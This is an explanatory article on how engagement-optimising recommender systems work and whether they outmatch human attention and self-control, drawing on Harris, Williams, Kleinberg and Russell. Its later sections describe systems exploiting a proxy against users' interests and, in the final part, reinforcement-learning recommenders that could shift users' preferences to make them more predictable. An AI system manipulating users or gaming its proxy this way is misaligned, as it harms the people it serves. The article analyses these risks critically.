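# Machine optimisation against human attention: the argument that people are outmatched

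## Attention, engagement and how a feed learns what holds people

Social media feeds, video services and chatbots depend on people spending time with them, and the companies behind them use machine learning to find out what keeps a person watching, reading or talking. Feeds and video services do this mostly with a recommender system, software that predicts how a person will respond to each available item and uses the predictions to choose what to show. It learns from engagement, the recorded behaviour that a company treats as a sign of interest, such as watch time, clicks, likes, replies and return visits. Critics argue that people are outmatched by such systems. Others think the systems are less powerful than their reputation suggests, or that people mostly get what they choose. The dispute draws on the psychology of attention, the economics of advertising and the engineering of a few very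 large services.

### Limited attention and limited self-control

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave the standard account of why attention is worth competing for. In a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) excerpts, he observed that a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, because rabbits eat it. Information likewise uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the recipient. Simon suggested that friends calculate what the *New York Times* cost them, including the hours they spent reading it. He also argued, as a design rule, that a new computer system reduces the demands on people's attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out.

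A recommender system passes that test in one respect, since it sifts far more than anyone could read and selects a few dozen items. But *Push and Pull* (Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent, 2024) argues that past a certain scale limited attention makes curation unavoidable, and that whoever controls the curation gains influence. Its model multiplies each item's value to the reader by a weight that falls down the list, then adds up the results. A common choice for the weight at position *n* is 1/log₂(*n* + 1), which counts the first item in full, the second at 63% and the tenth at 29%, so the order of a feed matters as well as its contents.

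Psychologists use "attention" more narrowly, to mean focusing on some things at the expense of others. In Colin Cherry's experiments of 1953, listeners heard a different message in each ear and repeated one of them aloud. They usually noticed if the voice in the other ear changed from a man's to a woman's, but could report almost nothing of what it said. Focus is also partly involuntary. Jan Theeuwes found in 1992 that one oddly coloured shape slowed people who were searching for a different shape, even though colour was irrelevant to their task. In experiments that Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell published in 1995, people were slower and made more mistakes just after switching tasks, even when they knew the switch was coming and had time to prepare. These laboratory effects are often a fraction of a second. They show that attention has limits, but not how much an evening with a phone affects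 anyone.

Limited self-control differs from limited attention in that it is a gap between what people do in the moment and what they would choose for themselves beforehand or on reflection. Someone who misses a friend's message because forty others arrived with it has run short of attention. If they instead open the app to read the message and look up an hour later wishing they had stopped, they may have been attentive the whole time. Better filtering helps in the first case and could make things worse in the second. Some habits help with both problems. Simon's father taught him never to sign anything in front of a salesman, a rule that gives the buyer time to think and also binds him before the pitch begins.

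### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

X, formerly Twitter, offers the most detailed public view of a working feed because it has released parts of its code several times since 2023. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the roughly 615,000 lines of the 2025 version backwards from the finished timeline. They found 13 places where live code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had left out, and they note that outsiders cannot confirm that the published code is the code that runs. X added much of the missing detail in August 2026, including the weights it gives to different signals, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The outline below is therefore well documented for X, though there is some doubt about the exact settings at any moment.

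The process begins when a user opens the "For You" timeline. In the version that Bekavac and Mayer studied, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. To find the strangers' posts, the system that X (2026) describes in its notes to a May 2026 release uses a pair of neural networks. One turns the user's history into a list of numbers, the other does the same for every post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, call this "two-tower" design the standard one. Its ancestor, matrix factorisation, works the same way in miniature: each user *u* and item *i* gets a list of typically 20 to 100 numbers, and the predicted score is their inner product,

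s(u, i) = p_u · q_i,

which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. One entry might turn out to track a taste for comedy over drama. Nobody puts it there, because the model works out the entries from the behaviour of many users, and that is how one person's clicks come to inform another's feed.

Filters then discard duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked accounts. A ranking model estimates how likely the user is to respond to each remaining post in each of several ways. X's May 2026 notes list fifteen responses, including liking, replying, reposting and lingering, as well as muting the author and reporting the post. The model is a transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies chatbots. X reports that it has removed every hand-written feature from the system and that the model learns relevance from each user's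 history of engagement. Video services predict other things. *Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a service with more than 100 million daily users, where the ranking stage estimates the chance that a person will watch a video for more than three seconds. A final stage cuts 50 videos to the six that the user gets.

A list of predictions does not yet settle an order. The system needs one number per post, and X obtains it with a weighted sum:

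score = Σ (weight of response × predicted probability of response).

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish predicting a response, which can be checked against data, from deciding how much a reply is worth compared with a like, which is the platform's judgement. Some companies hand part of that judgement to another model. *UniRec* (2026), tested on data from the Chinese short-video service Kuaishou, compares fixed-weight sums with methods that learn how to combine the predictions. Somebody still has to decide what the learned combination should optimise.

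After summing a post's score, the system adjusts it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's AI-assisted reading of X's August 2026 code, describes a rule that cuts the second post by the same author to 62.5% of its score and another that multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. The system then sorts the posts, checks the top ones again for spam and violence, and mixes in advertisements.

The service then records what the user did, and the record becomes training data. De Pasquale and colleagues describe the resulting loop, in which the system determines what people see, people react, and their reactions shape the next model. The data therefore reflect the system's earlier choices. A missing click may mean that the user wasn't interested or that the system never showed the post, and items near the top get extra clicks because of their position. X's feed can also shift after a few taps,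 well before anyone retrains the model, because the model takes a user's recent actions as an input.

The separate stages are starting to merge. *OneTrans-V2* (2026) describes a commercial recommender in which one model does the retrieval, pre-ranking and ranking that three models used to do. Bekavac and Mayer quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, telling investors that his company is working to merge large language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

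### A worked example

Suppose three posts have passed the filters and the system counts only three responses. A like has a weight of 1, a reply 10, and a tap on "not interested" −5. All the numbers are invented.

| Post | Chance of like | Chance of reply | Chance of "not interested" | Score, reply weight 10 | Score, reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 | **0.20** |
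| Quarrel over a local election | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | **0.30** | 0.10 |
| Recipe video | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The quarrel's first score is (1 × 0.05) + (10 × 0.04) − (5 × 0.03) = 0.30, which puts it in first place. Halving the weight on replies lowers its score to 0.10 and drops it to last, while the photo moves to first. The user's tastes and the predictions are the same in both columns. The photo overtakes the quarrel when the reply weight falls below about 8.3, a change an engineer could make by editing one number in a settings file.

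Real changes can be as large. Li and Gao note that X's published weight for a reply fell from 13.5 in the 2023 code to 5.0 in August 2026. In July 2026 X raised the visibility of posts between people who follow each other. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, quotes the company's head of product, Nikita Bier, as saying that the system had lacked information about mutual follows and that users' replies had filled up with strangers. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the change works by raising a single term, the reply weight, from 5 to 20 for original posts by mutual followers. Smaller adjustments are frequent. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of successive releases, Mick reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 about three months later.

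In the August code, a like has a weight of 0.5 and a report −234. These weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will like or report the post, not the number of likes or reports it already has, so some people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that a modest weight on them would barely affect a post's score.

### Testing on users

Engineers decide whether to keep a change by running an A/B test. They assign users at random to two groups, give one group the new version, and compare what the groups do. With enough users, random assignment makes the groups similar in other respects, so a difference in their behaviour is good evidence that the change caused it.

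*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports a typical case from Kwai, a short-video app, in Brazil. For seven days, the app used a new method of retrieving videos on 7.32% of devices and kept the old one on 14.64% for comparison. Time spent per device rose by 0.37%, and a measure of how many users still returned after a week rose by 0.19%. In a week-long test on 5% of traffic at Kuaishou, *UniFormer* (2026) raised time spent in the main app by 0.10% and time spent watching videos by 0.73%.

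If the average user spent an hour a day in the app, a 0.10% gain would add less than four seconds a day for each person, but about 100,000 hours a day across 100 million users. A company can run such tests continually and keep each winning version, so testing acts as a second layer of learning on top of the model. De Pasquale and colleagues write that training directly for long-term results such as retention is difficult because the feedback is sparse and arrives late. An A/B test can still favour versions that bring people back, even when the model predicts only the next tap.

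The measures do not always move together. *Denoising Neural Reranker* reports a test on live users in which likes and comments rose slightly while watch time and sharing fell slightly. With a result like that, engineers have to choose which measure counts for more. These published tests last about a week and come from teams presenting methods that worked, but they are strong evidence that engineers can shift behaviour by small, measurable amounts. None of the measures shows whether users were glad of the extra time, and how far engagement can stand in for that is a separate problem.

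### How time becomes revenue

Most large feeds are free to use, and advertisers pay for them. Revenue from a user is roughly the time spent multiplied by the number of advertisements per minute and the price of showing each one. If a person scrolls for 30 minutes and sees an advertisement every two minutes, at a hypothetical price of $5 per thousand showings, the session contains 15 advertisements and earns 7.5 cents. Ten more minutes would add 2.5 cents at almost no extra cost to the company. The behaviour log can also raise the price, since advertisers will pay more to reach likely buyers. That is why Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, described the feed as "a product at the core of its monetization strategy".

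Wojtowicz and colleagues call the arrangement an "attentional bargain", in which people come for things they want to see and accept that these come bundled with things someone else wants them to see. Space near the top of a feed is limited, so an advertisement usually pushes out something the user would have preferred. A company that shows too many advertisements drives people away and loses the user time it was selling to advertisers.

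A recommender can increase sales without a similar increase in use. In the *OneTrans-V2* test, which split users evenly at random, the main measure, the value of goods sold per user, rose by 9.74%, while the number of days on which people used the service rose by only 0.25%. A shop's recommender can succeed by helping people find what they want quickly, whereas a feed funded by advertising earns more when people stay longer.

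### Ranking, interface and content

People often blame "the algorithm" for the combined effects of three separate things: the ranking algorithm, interface features and content. The ranking algorithm selects the items and puts them in order. Interface features control how the items arrive. Infinite scroll keeps loading posts so the page never ends, autoplay starts the next video without a tap, and notifications reach people who are doing something else. The content is the posts and videos themselves, which on most feeds come from other users.

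Gripping content, personalised ranking, and design features such as infinite scroll and notifications can each exist without the others. A chronological feed can scroll forever, and a television channel runs one programme into the next without identifying the viewer. A gripping serial is still gripping on a disc. They also bear on different human limits. A notification captures attention and disrupts what a person was doing. Infinite scroll removes a natural stopping point, which matters most to people who find it hard to stop.

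The three affect one another. Autoplay adds watch time that nobody actively chose, and a ranking model trained on watch time may count it as interest. De Pasquale and colleagues note that creators move towards the formats and topics that draw high engagement, so a ranking rule can eventually change the supply of content. These interactions make it hard to tell from ordinary usage figures which feature is responsible, so a good experiment changes one thing at a time. In the Kwai test, both groups had the same ranking stages and only the retrieval method differed, so the extra 0.37% of time came from the change in retrieval. The test doesn't measure what autoplay or notifications add.

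## The argument that people are outmatched

In the tests that companies publish, engineers raise use by a fraction of a percent at a time. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, believes that such methods have added up to a power over what billions of people attend to, and therefore over what they think. He made this case to a subcommittee of the US Senate Commerce Committee on 25 June 2019, as head of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit he had co-founded. He put forward the asymmetry argument, the claim that systems trained on vast amounts of behavioural data can exploit the limits of human attention faster than people can defend themselves.

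### Harris's testimony

Harris performed magic as a child, and his written testimony, *Optimizing for Engagement* (2019), draws on that experience. A magician can fool an astrophysicist without knowing any astrophysics, because he only needs to know his audience's weaknesses. When he asks a volunteer to pick any card, she feels she is choosing freely, but he has already influenced her choice. Harris argued that people worried about when machines would surpass human strengths and take their jobs, but overlooked the earlier point at which machines could exploit human weaknesses. On this view, a recommender can outmatch a person without general intelligence if it is good at predicting what will keep them on the platform.

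Harris described a series of techniques that he thought each went deeper than the last. Pulling down a feed to refresh it works like a slot machine, since the reward comes unpredictably. Infinite scroll removes the cues that tell people to stop. Follower counts and likes get people to seek attention from one another. Companies then began to compete on whose algorithm best predicts what will hold each user's attention. Harris called this a "race to the bottom of the brain stem", because he thought competition was driving companies to appeal to ever more basic impulses.

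Harris's main example was a person who opens YouTube, remembers having lost whole evenings there, and resolves that this time will be different, but two hours later realises they have done it again. Harris said that telling this person to have more self-control ignores the fact that YouTube has "a supercomputer pointed at your brain". The company keeps a model of each user, which he compared to a voodoo doll. Every click, like and view makes the model behave more like the person, and YouTube tests millions of videos on it to find out which ones will keep the real viewer watching. He likened the contest to a chess game against Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, which the viewer will lose because YouTube's machines calculate too many moves ahead.

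The doll is a fair picture of the two-tower method, but a less fair picture of how much the company knows. A user's numbers summarise how that person has responded to posts or videos, and they can predict the next response without containing a reason for it. Harris went further, telling the senators that platforms could predict whether users were lonely, and could predict their sexuality before they knew it themselves. He also mentioned the popular belief that Facebook listens through phone microphones, which people hold because things they have just discussed turn up in their feeds. He said that forensic checks had found no listening, and that the truth was creepier because Facebook could predict the conversation. But people remember a post that matched a conversation and forget the hundreds that didn't, so these coincidences are weak evidence of how good the predictions are.

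Harris now works mostly on artificial intelligence and has extended the argument to it. In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he called social media a "little baby AI" that only picked which posts people saw and in what order, and he blamed it for wrecking democracies and producing an anxious, depressed generation. In another, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed on 2 April, he compared the mind to software with security holes. When his host suggested that whatever holds attention could sometimes be good for people too, Harris agreed, up to a limit. He guessed that most people, looking back on a week of their lives, would want about a quarter of the screen time they have now. This guess is easier to test than a statement about control, because researchers can ask people how much they want to use a service and compare the answers with usage logs.

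Eight days later, in a conversation that The Singju Post (2026) also transcribed, he said that anyone who looked at social media's incentives could have roughly predicted where it would lead. He sees the same pattern in chatbots, where companies now race to "hack human attachment".

### Williams on what attention is for

Harris says less about why losing an hour matters. James Williams, who worked on strategy at Google before he trained as a philosopher at Oxford, wrote a book about this, *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018). He treats attention as the means by which people pursue their own goals, so anything that diverts it interferes with how they run their lives.

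In a chapter called *The Faulty GPS* (2018), Williams asks readers to list their goals, such as learning the piano or spending more time with their family, and to compare them with the numbers on a technology company's dashboards, such as views, clicks and time on site. He writes that nobody wakes up wondering how much time they can spend on social media that day. He imagines a GPS device that takes a driver a few streets from the destination, then several miles away, then to a different city. The driver would return the device, yet people put up with the equivalent from their phones. The comparison is inexact because a driver types in an address and can easily see the error, whereas people often open a feed with no particular goal. Williams acknowledges this and replies that technology should then help them work out what their goals are.

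In *The Citizen is the Product* (2018), Williams describes what people give up when they attend to something as "possible futures forgone". An extra hour on social media takes the place of sleep, and an extra episode of a series may take the place of a talk with an anxious child. He sorts these losses into three levels of depth. Someone who picks up the phone to check a train time and watches videos instead has lost the "spotlight", the attention that serves the task in hand. If months of such evenings crowd out piano practice, they have lost the "starlight", which guides people towards longer-term goals. The deepest level is the "daylight", the capacity to reflect and decide which goals are worth having. Williams offers these categories as a way of thinking and doesn't claim that they are scientific. Researchers could use usage logs and a survey to show that someone hadn't spent an evening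 as they intended, but would learn very little from them about whether the person had become worse at deciding what to want.

Williams also argues that resisting has become harder because many people in the West have thrown off, often with good reason, the limits that religion and custom used to set on how they spent their time. They must now set their own limits, just as the supply of diversions has grown rapidly. In support he cites the "ego-depletion" hypothesis, which holds that willpower runs down with use, but a 2016 replication by 23 laboratories found an effect close to zero. His argument doesn't depend on this hypothesis, because it requires only that self-control often fails.

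He argues only that people behave differently in different environments and that companies build the environments. He does not claim that people are addicted, or that the trouble lies in hidden manipulation. He grants that the technology has brought large benefits but refuses to weigh them against the harms, because he thinks this would mean accepting technology that works against its users. He therefore assumes that the technology does work against its users, which critics of the argument dispute. He is also impatient with calls to wait for randomised trials, which he compares to asking for proof that an approaching army has bullets in its guns. He thought that most research of this kind was hardly feasible, but companies already ran randomised tests on their users routinely, so a large part of the obstacle was that outsiders had no access.

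### The argument in five premises

Neither man sets out his case as a series of steps, but the two accounts fit together as follows.

1. The limits of human attention and self-control are widely shared and change slowly.
2. Records of behaviour reveal those limits.
3. The system's objective departs from the user's interest.
4. The system improves faster than the user learns.
5. The user can neither see what the system is doing nor match it.

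Therefore people lose time and attention in ways they would not choose, and the gap widens.

The argument holds that people share limits on attention, which Harris described in 2026 as being born with a "Paleolithic brain". Laboratory work on attention supports the general point, though it applies to some designs more than others. Infinite scroll is the same for everyone, so it works only if most people share the weakness it exploits. Personalised ranking can work well even when people differ, provided that each user resembles some others. Harris also claims that attention spans are shrinking, which would tighten the limits, but the argument doesn't depend on that claim.

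**Data reveal people's weaknesses.** Williams places this in the history of advertising. John Wanamaker, who owned department stores around 1900, supposedly complained that half his advertising was wasted and he didn't know which half. The internet largely solved this problem by letting companies record what each person viewed, searched for and bought. Websites then adopted measures from advertising, such as clicks and time on site, as their ordinary measures of success. The records don't show whether fascination or weakness kept a person watching, and an optimiser that searches for whatever raises watch time will find both.

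**A different objective.** The whole argument depends on this premise. Without it, the other four could describe a very helpful system, one that detects a person's weak points and gets better every week at helping with them. Few people object to a spam filter because they can't follow how it works. Williams's contrast between personal goals and company dashboards shows that the two differ, but they can still align much of the time. If a person wants half an hour of entertainment and a company wants them to stay, their aims don't conflict until the half-hour is up.

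**Different speeds.** Williams describes a "treadmill of incompetence": products change so often that users know them well enough to operate them but never well enough to be in control. X's repeated changes to its weights during 2026 fit that description. Even gains of 0.1% a week would compound to about 5% over a year if they all lasted. But people also learn, and they pass on what they learn. Parents compare rules, and a trick for silencing notifications can spread through an office in a day. Nobody has a common unit for comparing how fast products improve with how fast people learn, so this premise is plausible but unproven.

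Users can see little of how these services work. Even X's published code has gaps, and most services publish far less. Harris adds that a user who tries to resist has "a thousand engineers" working against them. Knowing more may not help much. While he was at Google, Williams pinned Wikipedia's list of cognitive biases beside his desk, hoping to become less susceptible to them, but it didn't help at all.

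### How strong a conclusion?

In his testimony, Harris moves quickly from a viewer who loses two hours on YouTube to the claim that this kind of loss is normal, and then to the claim that algorithms control the thoughts of two billion people. The later claims need much more evidence than the first example.

| Claim | Premises it needs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Systems can win some of a person's time against their wishes | Shared limits, revealing data and a different objective, each holding some of the time | Nothing more |
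| They usually do | All five, for most people and most of the time | That people who regret the lost time rarely find a defence that works |
| They control what people think and do | All five | That holding attention changes beliefs and actions, and steers them in some direction |

A person can lose time against their wishes to software that learns nothing about them. When Williams was at school, he loaded Tetris onto his graphing calculator, began opening it in class without deciding to, and failed a calculus test. The game held no data about him and never changed. Regret about an evening on YouTube is therefore not by itself evidence of a powerful optimiser. To measure what learning adds, researchers have to compare a feed that learns with one that doesn't.

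"Usually" can refer to how often people watch longer than they intended or to how much of their viewing time was unintended. Suppose someone intends to watch for 45 minutes every evening and always watches for an hour. A critic can truthfully say that this person loses every time, but the company can truthfully reply that they mostly get what they came for, since three-quarters of their viewing was time they wanted to spend. The premise about different speeds matters here, unlike in the case of the occasional lost evening, because a user who learned quickly would have found a way to stop by the second week.

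Harris based the claim about control on a YouTube executive's statement that recommendations drive 70% of the site's traffic, and on the more than one billion hours people watched each day. He concluded that algorithms had "already taken control of two billion people's thoughts". But recommendations cause less of this viewing than the 70% figure suggests, since some viewers would otherwise have searched for the same video or one much like it. Watching a video also doesn't mean believing it. A system built to raise watch time isn't designed to promote any particular opinion, and it will show flat-Earth videos to one person and astronomy lectures to another if that keeps them watching.

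Harris suggests a way that capturing attention could lead to control. A company can build better predictions, or it can make people easier to predict by getting them used to simpler and simpler stimuli. The second would be a preference shift, a change in what people want that the system itself has caused. This could happen, and someone with access to a feed's settings could also use it to steer people toward a chosen belief. But figures for traffic and viewing time do not show that either has happened. Showing that would require evidence of what people believed and did before and after using the feed.

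### The chess analogy

The comparison with Kasparov is right that when the gap in skill is large enough, extra effort makes no difference and the loser often can't tell which move lost the game. Harris used chess again in 2026, this time with Kasparov as the loser, to IBM's computer Deep Blue in the 1990s. Williams prefers the board game Go. He reports that Google's DeepMind applied the technology behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion, to YouTube's recommendations. He adds that training a program to play a game is much like training one to advertise, since both learn from a mass of data to raise a single number.

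But programs that play board games have an advantage that recommenders lack. AlphaGo improved by playing huge numbers of games against itself. This worked because the rules of Go determine exactly who has won. Nobody has an equally exact simulator of a person, so a feed has to learn from real people's reactions, and it records only what they do on the service. The typical ranking model also predicts only the next response, not a long sequence of them. A/B tests give some information about later effects, but only for the average user, not for one viewer on one evening. Williams himself expects that advertisers will never be able to predict some part of human life.

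Chess is also zero-sum: one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a person enjoys 30 minutes of scrolling and regrets the next 10. At the advertising rates used earlier, the company earns 7.5 cents from the first 30 minutes, and both benefit. Only the last 10 minutes resemble a zero-sum game, because the company earns 2.5 cents from time the person regrets spending.

The chess analogy understates the companies' advantage in one respect, because Kasparov has to play by fixed rules, while a company can redesign the screen overnight. But users can change the conditions too, by switching off notifications, leaving the phone in another room, or having a friend set the passcode on a time limit. Legislators can change the conditions for everyone, and Harris asked the senators to do so by placing fiduciary duties on the companies, like those a lawyer owes a client.

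Most importantly, users can leave. Unlike a chess player, who forfeits the game by walking away, someone who closes the app gets the rest of the evening back, and they don't have to understand the ranking model or out-predict it to do so. This weakens the premise that users must match the system to be safe from it. But leaving in the middle of a session takes the self-control that the argument assumes is scarce, so a decision made beforehand, away from the screen, is more likely to work. Quitting altogether can cut someone off from plans their friends make on the service, and Williams objects that people should not have to choose between technology that works against them and none at all.

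### Competition among services

Harris and Williams think competition pushes companies to waste people's time, even if people can leave for a company that doesn't. Williams argues that when so many services compete for the same attention, designers inevitably end up appealing to impulse. Harris gives the example of autoplay, which he says every company uses because each fears losing to a rival that does.

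Some invented numbers show how this could work. Two video apps each get 30 minutes a day from the same person, who is happy with an hour in total. One app adds autoplay, and its time rises to 40 minutes while its rival's falls to 25. The rival then adds autoplay, and each ends up with 33. Each company gets more time by adding the feature whatever the other does, so both add it, and the person now watches for 66 minutes a day. Nobody at either company has to wish the viewer harm. Williams writes that no designer goes into the work to make people's lives worse, and he blames the incentives. Formal models can make his point about incentives more exact.

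This is a good answer to anyone who expects relief from switching between ad-funded feeds, since the new service makes money the same way as the old one. But it depends on revenue rising with time spent and on people choosing between services in the moment. A company that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing directly from an extra hour of use, although it may still want heavy use if heavy users are the ones who renew. A parent choosing apps for a child's phone may prefer the one that is easier to stop using, so a company that sells to parents can profit from restraint. Where such buyers are scarce, a single company that gives up autoplay mostly loses viewers to the others, which is why Harris wants a rule that binds them all.

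## How a system can exploit users without anyone intending it

Harris and Williams blame competition for attention more than they blame any designer. Many machine-learning researchers go further and think a system could exploit its users even if its makers had no commercial motive. They think the problem starts with a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. No company can record whether people are glad they used its service, so engineers build the system to raise watch time or clicks instead. When the proxy and the user's interest diverge, the system raises the proxy, even if the engineers have no theory of human weakness.

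### Optimising a proxy

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the general pattern to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023). In artificial intelligence, a machine counts as intelligent if its actions are likely to achieve its objective. People supply the objective, and the machine finds a way to reach it. Russell calls this the "standard model" and notes that economics and statistics use the same approach. It works well when people can state exactly what they want, as with checkmate in chess, but nobody can state exactly what makes an evening's viewing worthwhile.

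A proxy can be right nearly all the time and still fail when an optimiser searches for whatever scores highest on it. Suppose a service has 1,000 videos, and for 990 of them people watch longer the more they enjoy the video. People watch the other ten to the end but come away annoyed. Someone who picked a video at random would get one of the ten only 1% of the time, but an optimiser that sorts the collection by watch time could put all ten at the top.

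Kristina Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, gives a reason to expect the errors to be biased in one direction. She uses "functional misalignment" to mean the gap between the behaviour a system predicts and people's goals, which exists even when the system works as designed. Quick, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and more consistent from person to person, so a model trained on behaviour predicts them better. For example, a service can record that someone annoyed by a headline clicked within a second, but not that they later decided they had been reading too much about politics.

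Clicks then become training data, and small early differences grow. Lerman cites MusicLab, an experiment in which people chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. The ranking was not personalised, yet a few songs got most of the downloads, and a song's popularity varied widely between identical runs. Quality, as judged by a separate control group, predicted popularity poorly. People who post also adapt to rankings. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives the example of American politicians, who became less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention.

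Lerman uses the same mechanisms to explain political polarisation and adolescent eating disorders. Her paper proposes a framework and reports no experiment, and she accepts that researchers still dispute whether social media causes poor mental health. Her point about quick reactions doesn't depend on that dispute, and researchers could test it by comparing how well models predict clicks with how well they predict considered ratings.

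### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this kind of failure mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. The company in their model wants only to make its users happy, but it can see only what they do. They compare it to a party host who notices that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed the refill.

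In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and items arrive one at a time. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, knowing how such visits turn out on average. Four quantities describe the situation:

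- *v*, the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested;
- *W*, the value of whatever else the person could do in the time one item takes;
- *q*, the "span", which is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more;
- *p*, the "moreishness", which is the chance that an item draws the impulsive self on to the next one.

A simplified case leaves out the span and gives every item the same net value, meaning its value minus *W*. The user sees a second item with probability *p*, a third with probability *p*², and so on, so the expected session length is 1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1 − *p*) items.

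| | Chance of being drawn on | Net value per item | Expected session | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 items | 1 |
| Feed B | 0.5 | 1 | 2 items | 2 |

A company that judged the feeds by session length would choose A, which keeps people five times as long, even though users would be better off with B, which gives them twice the value.

The full model also allows for people losing interest. A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested and gains *v* − *W* from each item. In the second, it has had enough, but the impulsive self carries on, and each further item costs the user *W*. Adding the phases gives

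expected session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the expected value is negative, the reflective self never opens the app, and both quantities are zero. In an invented example, the item value is 3, the alternative is worth 1, the span is 0.5, and only the moreishness changes.

| Moreishness | Expected session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 items | 4 |
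| 0.5 | 3 items | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 items | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 items | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 items (user has quit) | 0 |

An engineer who raised moreishness step by step would see one successful test after another while the user got less and less from the service. Then the user would abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and they prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit.

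Moreishness isn't always bad, since gripping items are often better too. If the value of an item in the example were 3 plus its moreishness, the user would benefit most at a moreishness of about 0.29. Sessions would be longest at about 0.85, where the user's benefit again falls to zero. Raising engagement therefore helps the user until moreishness reaches about 0.29, and harms them after that. The company can't tell from session lengths whether it has passed that point.

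Kleinberg and colleagues also show when engagement is a good guide to what is best for the user. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, the feed with the longest sessions is close to the best one. Otherwise, choosing feeds by engagement can favour content that is more moreish, or content that takes longer to deliver less, such as a series of instructional videos where one short video would have done.

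If the model is right, a different source of revenue may not be enough to fix the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a browser plug-in, built by someone with no financial interest, that re-ranks a feed for the user's benefit. If the plug-in can learn only from behaviour, it will favour the same moreish items. A subscription service that took long sessions as a sign of happy customers would make the same mistake.

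In another respect, the model is milder than Harris's argument, because its users know how their visits usually go and so, on average, are never worse off than if they had stayed away. People who underestimate how strongly a feed will tempt them to keep scrolling could be worse off. The model also treats the reflective self's judgement as the person's true interest. It contains no data, so field experiments are needed to test whether real people have self-control problems of this kind.

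### Retention and surveys

Besides session length, companies count how many people come back, and many run satisfaction surveys. If these measures correct the proxy's errors, the problem is smaller than the tables above suggest.

Return visits partly correct this, because in the model the reflective self decides whether to come back. Suppose users differ in what else they could be doing. With the same item value and span as before, raising the moreishness from 0.5 to 0.8 drives away everyone whose alternative is worth between 1 and 2 per item. Those who remain stay for six items instead of three. If fewer than half the users leave, total time on the service still rises, but the number of visitors falls, and a company that tracks that number will notice. The company learns less about the users who stay, because they return whether they benefit a little or a lot.

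A service can ask users about the benefit directly in surveys, but surveys produce far less data than clicks do. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest using them to find out what kind of content a service has, and so how far to trust engagement. If satisfaction falls as already long sessions get longer, the content is probably more moreish than lasting. Changes to the interface can give similar clues. If many people leave as soon as the app suggests a break, the impulsive self was probably keeping them there. If autoplay increases viewing time much more for celebrity gossip than for science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

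So a careful company could learn a lot about its own proxy. A retention measure also changes what the system is built to do, because it rewards results that arrive weeks later. Some researchers think this introduces a different danger.

### Changing the user

In the two-selves model, people's tastes stay the same, but a system that plans over many steps might do better by changing them. Developers usually build such a system with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequences of actions bring the highest total reward. A "myopic" system optimises only for the best response to the next item.

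Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person clicks on 40% of the items in a varied feed. If the feed first showed them ten items about one political cause, they would click on only two, but afterwards they would click on 60% of items about that cause. Over 30 items, the varied feed would get 12 clicks and the single-cause feed would get 14. With fewer than 20 items, the single-cause feed would get fewer clicks than the varied one. A system that considered only the next click would never start showing the single cause, because the first item about it is less likely to be clicked. A system that learned from the longer sequence could do so without any concept of persuasion, because it would only have to learn that this order of items gets more clicks.

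Russell made this argument famous in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his claim that the best way to get clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. Computing's *Social media* reports that in his BBC Reith Lectures he compared the algorithms' success in controlling what people take in with that of dictators. A later submission to the Senate, *Stuart Russell Statement*, lists the gradual modification of people's "preferences and personalities" among the risks of existing systems.

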